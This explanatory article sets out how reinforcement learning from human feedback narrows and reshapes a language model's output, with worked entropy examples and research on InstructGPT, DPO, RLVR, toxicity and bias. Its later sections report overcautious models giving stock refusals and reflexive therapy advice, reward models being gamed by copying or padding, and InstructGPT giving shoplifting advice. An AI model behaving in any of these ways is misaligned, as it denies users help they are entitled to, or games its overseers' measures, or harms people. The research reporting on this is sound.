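# How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Changes the Predictability and Diversity of a Language Model's Output

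## What does it mean for a language model's output to be predictable or diverse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model, a program that generates text, to produce answers that people prefer. Human raters compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, which became the default for its customers in January 2022. RLHF and similar methods have since become a routine stage in building chatbots.

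As a side effect, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's answers to the same request more alike and the probabilities it assigns to them less reliable as predictions. Whether this makes the model more or less predictable depends on what "predictable" means, and the meanings are easiest to tell apart in a small numerical example.

### From tokens to an output distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the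 longer text. An answer grows in this way, token by token, and its total probability is a product. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_N:

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible answer to the prompt. Sampling means drawing an answer from this distribution.

Pretraining sets the initial probabilities. An algorithm runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, that this is a different task from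 answering a request.

The difference shows when someone types an instruction. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3 might well produce "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and more lines like it. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page that contains one such line may well be a list of them. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) printed InstructGPT's reply to the request, which began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

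Suppose a base model is given a prompt it handles naturally, "My favourite season is", and only four next tokens have any probability: "autumn" with 0.50, "spring" with 0.30, "summer" with 0.15 and "winter" with 0.05. These numbers are invented, but a well-trained base model would give "autumn" a probability of about 0.50 if half the writers in its training text who began a sentence this way continued with "autumn".

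### How spread out is the distribution?

Entropy measures the spread. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise: 1 bit for "autumn", the same as a coin toss, and 4.32 bits for "winter". Entropy is the average surprise over many samples:

H = 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.65 bits

Raising 2 to this power gives 3.1, the effective number of answers. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.1 equally likely answers. This is fewer than the four possible seasons because "winter" has a low probability. A third measure, which needs no logarithms, is the chance that two independent samples agree. Here it is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 0.37.

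For answers of many tokens, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, divide the entropy by the number of tokens and convert the result to the effective number of next tokens at an average step, which they call the branching factor. Small differences in the branching factor compound, so over 20 tokens a factor of 3 gives about 3.5 billion effective answers and a factor of 1.2 gives about 38.

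Whoever runs the model can change how spread out its token probabilities are without retraining it, usually by adjusting the temperature, T. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

| Temperature | autumn | spring | summer | winter | Entropy (bits) | Effective answers | Two samples agree |
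|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 3.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 3.7 | 0.29 |

As T approaches zero, every sample is "autumn". As T grows, the probabilities of the four seasons approach 0.25 each. Their ranking never changes, so temperature cannot make "winter" the most probable. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to reach a set total probability, such as 0.9. In the example, that cut removes "winter". A comparison of two models has to hold these settings fixed, because otherwise differences in output may come from the settings rather than the models.

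When entropy is computed over strings, two wordings of the same answer count as different answers. Suppose the model splits its 0.50 probability for "autumn" equally between "autumn" and the American "fall". The entropy rises by half a bit, to 2.15, and the effective number of answers goes from 3.1 to 4.4, though the model still names each of the four seasons as often as before. Researchers who want to measure diversity of content therefore have to group answers by meaning before they compute entropy.

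### Two kinds of diversity, and mode collapse

The season example concerns repeated answers to one prompt. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues call the variety among such answers per-input diversity. They distinguish it from across-input diversity, the variety among answers to different prompts. To measure both, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Let D be any score for how varied a set of texts is, such as a count of distinct word sequences. Per-input diversity is D computed on each prompt's 16 answers and averaged over the 500 prompts. Across-input diversity is D computed once, on the set of first answers to all 500 prompts.

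Per-input diversity can be low while across-input diversity is high. A model that always answers "autumn" for the favourite season, "blue" for the favourite colour and "Friday" for the favourite day has no per-input diversity, yet its answers to the three prompts are all different. A fall in across-input diversity suggests that answers to different questions have become more alike, for example by sharing an opening phrase or a layout. If D is entropy, across-input entropy equals the average per-input entropy plus the information that an answer carries about its prompt. A model can therefore lose nearly all of its per-input variety and keep much of its across-input variety, because different questions still need different answers.

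Mode collapse is the concentration of the output distribution on one or a few kinds of answer. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, and the term "mode collapse" arose in work on image generators that kept producing near-copies of a few pictures. If further training changed the probabilities of the four seasons to 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, entropy would drop to 0.58 bits and the effective number of answers to 1.5, and two samples would agree 82% of the time. The chance of seeing "winter" at least once in 16 answers would fall from 56% with the base model to 15%.

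Low entropy is appropriate when a question has one correct answer, such as what the capital of France is. For prompts with many acceptable answers, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between covering the valid answers and matching a target distribution over them, either of which a user might want. More diverse output doesn't necessarily match the target better. A model that assigns each season a probability of 0.25 covers the seasons better than the base model does, but its probabilities don't reflect how often people prefer each one.

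A model with a narrow distribution for one prompt also may or may not give different answers when the prompt changes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model whose default answer has narrowed from one that can no longer take up another view on request. If a model still completes "You love snow. My favourite season is" with "winter", it has kept an ability that may not be visible in its default answers.

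### Three senses of "predictable"

In one sense, output is predictable when an observer can easily guess the next sample. The best guess is the most probable answer, which is right half the time for the base model and 90% of the time for the narrowed model. Guessing generally gets easier as entropy falls.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests predictability with rock-paper-scissors. Each model played against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. A player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even against such an opponent. The base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a loss rate 15 percentage points higher than its win rate; for Meta's own chat version, the gap was 50 points. Meta trained the chat version to imitate good answers, selected the best samples and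 trained directly on preference pairs, so the result is evidence about post-training (all training after pretraining) more broadly than about reinforcement learning alone.

Another sense is calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, just as it rains on 70% of the days for which a good forecaster announces a 70% chance. A calibrated model can still be easy to guess, for example if it puts 0.99 on one answer to each question and is right 99 times in 100. It can also lack knowledge, like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning and is calibrated but useless. For open-ended questions, measuring calibration again requires grouping answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so Nakkiran,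 Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all wordings of an answer before comparing confidence with accuracy.

In the remaining sense, output is predictable when someone can forecast it from the training text. Someone who has counted how often each season appears in that text knows roughly what the base model will produce, but to forecast the narrowed model's output, they would also have to know what the raters liked. Researchers test this kind of predictability indirectly, by checking how well a model predicts text that people wrote. The usual measure is perplexity. Like the branching factor, it is an effective number of choices, but it averages surprise over that text instead of the model's own samples. A rise in perplexity indicates that the model's distribution has moved away from that of ordinary writing.

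RLHF tends to make output easier to guess, while it worsens calibration and makes the model's predictions match the training text less closely; later sections give the evidence. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports two of these changes. RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news and even chat data, and further training on each kind of text did not close the gap. The same models had lower perplexity on their own output. When they continued text they had generated themselves, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

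Calibration and forecastability from the training text usually decline together, but they are different properties. If 80% of web pages on some topic repeat a misconception, a base model that outputs the misconception 80% of the time is perfectly forecastable from the text but badly wrong about the topic. Training that corrects the misconception makes the model's output less forecastable from the text but improves its calibration on that question.

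### Why pretraining favours honest probabilities

Base models tend to be well calibrated because pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of log₂(1/q) over the tokens of the training text, where q is the probability the model gave to each token when predicting it from the preceding text.

Suppose that a certain sentence ends in "yes" in 70% of texts and in "no" in the other 30%, and that the model gives "yes" the probability q. Its average loss is

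L(q) = 0.7 × log₂(1/q) + 0.3 × log₂(1/(1 − q))

The loss is 1.00 bit at q = 0.5, 0.88 at 0.7, 1.10 at 0.9 and 2.00 at 0.99. Overstating the probability of "yes" lowers the loss a little when the text has "yes" and raises it a lot when the text has "no". The slope of the loss curve is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when q equals the true frequency.

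The same holds for any number of outcomes. If writers still choose the seasons with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the base model's loss on their sentences is 1.65 bits, which equals the entropy and is the lowest loss any model can achieve. The narrowed model's loss is 2.41 bits. The excess of 0.76 bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the writers' distribution and the narrowed model's. It measures how far one distribution is from the other and is zero only when they are identical.

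A model can be calibrated without matching its training text perfectly, which no real model does. Kalai and colleagues take all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss (in natural logarithms) with respect to s has the same size as the gap between the model's total probability for that group and the group's true share of the text. In the two-outcome case with q = 0.9, the gap and the slope are both 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. As long as a gap remains, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to learn that rescaling should do so during training.

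Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to the meaning of whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence is an easy way to reduce its loss, so pretraining should already have done it. The argument applies to averages over text that resembles the training data and gives no guarantee for a single prompt. It also applies only to the distribution at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the base model outputs "autumn" 68% of the time, though only half the writers chose it.

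A score that counts only correct answers does not have this property. Suppose a model earns one point each time its output matches the text, which has "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If the model samples "yes" and "no" at those rates, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, compared with 0.70 if it outputs "yes" every time.

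## How do human rankings turn a base model into an assistant?

Users of an assistant don't want a prediction of web text, so developers train the model to earn a high score, even if it then predicts text somewhat less well. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the gap between what pretraining optimises and what users want an objective mismatch. Nobody can write a formula for a funny reply or a good summary, so developers cannot train on the user's goal directly. Instead, they can train the model to imitate good examples, or they can infer a scoring rule from people's judgements and train the model to score well. OpenAI did both, in that order, to make InstructGPT.

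### Origins in games and summaries

The scoring approach began outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, which took them three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, because the reward model scored the rest. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

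Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Contractors chose the best of four continuations of a text. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's style to the original's in at least 86% of comparisons. Summarisation went less well, as the model trained on 60,000 choices learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the article. Contractors had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some apparently treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy, so their choices taught the model to copy.

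Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their contractors more closely and collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training was due to longer summaries.

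### Imitating demonstrations

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's online interface, and the contractors wrote others. The contractors classified about 57% of the customers' prompts as requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where many different answers would be acceptable.

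| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What people add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote answers and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, applied to different text. The SFT model therefore still predicts text, but now it predicts what a contractor would write in reply to a request.

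Ouyang and colleagues found that even at this stage, training beyond one pass through the demonstrations made the model worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, while human ratings kept improving. They therefore trained for 16 passes and picked the final version by its score from the reward model.

### From rankings to a reward

For the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking several answers at once meant reading the prompt only once for all of them, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

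The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. OpenAI removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. If a contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss on that pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt and treated them as one training example. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because it trained on the same answers repeatedly.

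The function σ converts a difference in reward into the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer, so the difference is the logarithm of the predicted odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward difference that matches the raters is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The average loss is then 0.673. It would be 0.693 if the model gave both answers the same reward, and 0.927 if it put A ahead by 2, thereby predicting that 88% of raters prefer A. Because this is again a cross-entropy loss, it is lowest when the reward model accurately represents how divided the raters are. Reinforcement learning then only tries to increase the reward and makes no direct use of this accuracy.

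The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance of winning. The formula assumes that every answer has a place on one scale. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score differences add up to 0.81, so A must beat C about 69% of the time. A single scale cannot represent two groups of raters with opposite tastes. If 60% of raters always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one, the reward model scores short answers 0.41 higher on every prompt, and the policy (the language model in training) gets no signal that it should sometimes write a long one.

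Two OpenAI contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious, 84% of raters would favour one answer in each pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.65. Agreement would also be 73% if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so the reward model had to infer from similar cases which verdicts were close. In a test that split the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% of the choices of the group left out of training.

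The instructions given to raters also affect the reward. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the second instruction is partly why InstructGPT hedges at length on simple questions.

### What reinforcement learning maximises

In the third stage, the policy writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The full objective is

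E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π(z) ]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from. E is an average over prompts x and the policy's own answers y in the first part, and over passages z of pretraining text in the second.

The first term is the reward. Maximising it alone is risky because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that optimising their sentiment reward without a constraint would have produced incoherent text.

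The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward for every answer that the policy makes more probable than the reference model did. The penalty's average is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and keeps answers within the range that the reward model can judge.

OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which makes the penalty small. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model gets a penalty of 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05. In the season example from the previous section, the reference model answers "autumn" with probability 0.50. If "autumn" has a reward 0.41 higher than the other seasons, a policy that always gives that answer gains 0.20 in average reward and gets a penalty of 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014, which is too small to keep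 the other three seasons among its answers.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Pretraining averages its loss over text that people wrote, so the loss is very large when a model rules out something people do write. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer that the policy stops producing drops out of the average. If the policy never produces "winter" again and rescales the probabilities of the other seasons, the penalty is about 0.001. A higher β penalizes dropped answers more heavily, but it also limits the improvements for which developers use reinforcement learning. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has an exact formula, derived in a later section.

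The last term is optional. It mixes ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning, with a weight γ of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every answer that the policy wrote. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several public tests of language ability, a drop known as an alignment tax. Raising β instead reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two of the tests. OpenAI calls the version with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. The term keeps the policy good at predicting web pages, but nothing in it favors varied answers to a customer's request.

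### What one update does

OpenAI adjusted the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each batch, OpenAI drew 512 prompts and sampled one answer to each from the policy at temperature 1. The reward model scored the finished answers, and OpenAI subtracted the KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value function, estimated the expected score. An answer's advantage is how far it scored above or below that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

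In the season example, suppose the reward model gives "spring" a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, with no KL penalty. The policy outputs "spring" 30% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.30. A sampled "spring" therefore has an advantage of +0.70, and a sampled "autumn" has an advantage of −0.30. This moves probability from "autumn" to "spring", even though "autumn" may be a good answer, because the update depends only on how each answer's reward compares with the expected reward.

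PPO limits the size of each step by clipping. With OpenAI's setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% within a batch. For "spring", the incentive to raise the probability ends at 0.36. The next batch starts from there, with a slightly higher expected score. Schulman and colleagues tested such limits on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. PPO with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged −0.39.

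Clipping compares the policy with its own state at the start of each batch, so it slows the policy's change but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move. A probability that rose 20% per batch would be about six times as high after ten batches, and InstructGPT's training ran for 500 batches. Those batches contained 256,000 sampled answers in total and used each prompt about eight times. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model throughout training.

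Updates use only answers that the policy samples. A good answer that is never sampled gets no reward, and it tends to lose probability as others gain, since the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1. The reward model also scores an answer only as a whole, so an update can strengthen an opening phrase or a layout that merely happened to accompany good content.

SFT and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second), while SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60. Raters clearly preferred the resulting model to GPT-3.

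Developers can also repeat the second and third stages, using new rankings of the latest policy's answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of commercial systems rarely stop after one pass and keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

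### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Training with human rankings and PPO is now one option among several. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence that starts with SFT and continues with PPO, a variant of PPO or a method that needs no reward model. The best-known method without a reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

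DPO starts from the exact formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward. Up to a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt, the reward of an answer equals β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward model's loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Each update makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

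Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the difference between the two terms is ln 1.5, so the ratio of A's probability to B's must grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model would choose A over B 98% of the time.

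In theory, DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same optimal policy. But standard DPO learns from a fixed set of ranked pairs of responses, while PPO repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy and scores them. With limited data, the two methods can produce different models, so a measurement of a DPO model is at best indirect evidence about PPO.

A language model can also replace the human raters in comparing answers, an approach called AI feedback. People may then contribute only a written rubric. This makes comparisons cheap, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may inherit the judging model's biases. A reward model has a related weakness, whether its data come from people or machines. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a reward model can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

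For some tasks, no judge of quality is necessary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method its name in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, a sequence that Ai2 kept for its later Olmo 3 models. The scores of the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, show what each stage contributed:

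| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference for its chat answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

Training on preferences made the model's chat answers much more appealing and its mathematics slightly worse. RLVR then raised the mathematics score above its starting point. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits verified rewards with much of the success of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But RLVR still maximises a score, so it too can favour one successful approach over others.

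Leading companies describe their methods in less detail than Ai2. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026, attributes better alignment to changes throughout the process, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summary of the model's training content, written for the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data alongside public web content, material from partners and text by human writers. Synthetic data complicates comparisons of newer models, because a base model trained partly on the output of earlier assistants may pick up some of their habits before its own post-training begins.

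The methods differ in ways that affect how far a finding about one applies to another:

| Method | What training uses | What sets the score | Does the model learn from its own new samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | No score, only imitation | No |
| RLHF | Prompts and a reward model | Human comparisons | Yes |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | Human or AI comparisons | Not in the standard form |
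| RLVR | Tasks with checkable results | A program | Yes |

The work on InstructGPT, the work on Reddit summaries, and the diversity experiments by Kirk and colleagues are about RLHF specifically. The rock-paper-scissors result for Llama 3.1 is about post-training in general, as is any other comparison between a base model and a finished assistant, because such a comparison measures the combined effect of every stage in between.

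Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model just before and just after that stage. Even the InstructGPT paper does not quite make this comparison. The SFT model it uses as a baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

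## What does the training do to quality and toxicity?

The evidence that RLHF improves answers starts with InstructGPT. Contractors compared its answers with other models' on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time.

Part of that lead comes from GPT-3's failure to recognise instructions, which a better prompt can partly fix. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix of example requests and answers that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with the best prefix. Training mattered more than size, since contractors preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. The full-size InstructGPT also won about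 73% of comparisons with the SFT model, so reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone.

The judges included the contractors whose rankings were used to train the reward model. A second group, which had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors, so their agreement is only weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

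InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 added other information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 69% for InstructGPT, so nearly all of the gain came with reinforcement learning. More true answers do not imply better calibration, and InstructGPT still accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited "some experts" and several theories.

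### How researchers score toxicity

OpenAI measured toxicity with a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The test uses 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. The model continues the first half of each sentence. Perspective API, a Google service that detects abusive comments, then gives the continuation a score from 0 to 1, which is a calibrated probability that the text is toxic. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

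Perspective API's toxicity scores are imperfect. They matched the researchers' own judgments on 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Such classifiers also overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, this happened with 87% of toxic prompts and 50% of non-toxic ones. The measure depends on variety as well as toxicity. If samples are independent and equally likely to be toxic, a 50% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 requires only 2.7% of samples to be toxic. A model that repeated one continuation 25 times, with that continuation toxic for 2.7% of prompts, would produce the same share of toxic text but score 2.7% instead of 50%. Training that narrows the output distribution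 can therefore lower this score without making the typical answer less toxic.

### InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the request

OpenAI used a measure without this problem. For each of 5,000 prompts, the researchers took one continuation at temperature 0 and averaged the Perspective scores. They did this with no instruction, with a request to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and with a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

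| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's average toxicity was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

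Switching from the respectful to the offensive instruction raised GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05, the SFT model's by 0.06 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed this effect, and reinforcement learning more than tripled it. The training increased obedience much more than it removed the ability to write toxic text. Someone who knows the instruction can therefore predict the tone of InstructGPT's output better than the tone of GPT-3's.

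Human ratings on 1,729 of the prompts gave similar results, with InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful. Raters found the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least and rated them worst at following on from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text, which is less likely to offend.

These results fit OpenAI's instruction to its contractors to put helpfulness first. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced similar questions, including "How can I get away with murder?" InstructGPT answered the question with advice on shoplifting.

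### Bias and certainty

To test for bias, OpenAI used pairs of sentences that differ only in the person or group they mention, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. The researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences to compute the entropy of its choice between them. The entropy is 1 bit if the model has no preference and 0 if it is certain.

Without an instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 had almost the same entropy, at about 0.74 bits on Winogender, a test of gender and occupation, and 0.41 on CrowS-Pairs, a broader test of stereotypes. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.70 bits on Winogender and 0.24 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 0.80 and 0.36 for GPT-3. An entropy of 0.24 bits corresponds to a 96% preference for one sentence over the other.

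Asking InstructGPT for unbiased text lowered the entropy of its choices between paired sentences, which this measure counts as more bias. Entropy shows how strongly the model prefers one sentence, but not which one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and concluded that the instructed models seemed more certain whether or not their choices matched a stereotype.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that large RLHF models from Anthropic, another AI developer, had gender biases that closely resembled those of ordinary language models at a lower temperature. RLHF can thus turn a base model's mild association between an occupation and one gender into a strong one, even if no rater rewarded it.

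### Training for harmlessness

Bai and colleagues also made harmlessness an explicit goal, which OpenAI had not done. For the helpfulness dataset, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies at each step. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal that is ideal when someone is trying to provoke harm is useless to someone who wants help. Large reward models trained on both datasets learned to tell these situations apart. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than policies trained for both goals, which remained very helpful.

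Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. This reduced across-input diversity, since different questions received one stock answer. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers picked the most harmful reply, so the comparisons contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but none of an excellent answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains what is wrong with the request and tries to change the user's mind. A flat refusal was easy to learn and already scored near the top. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

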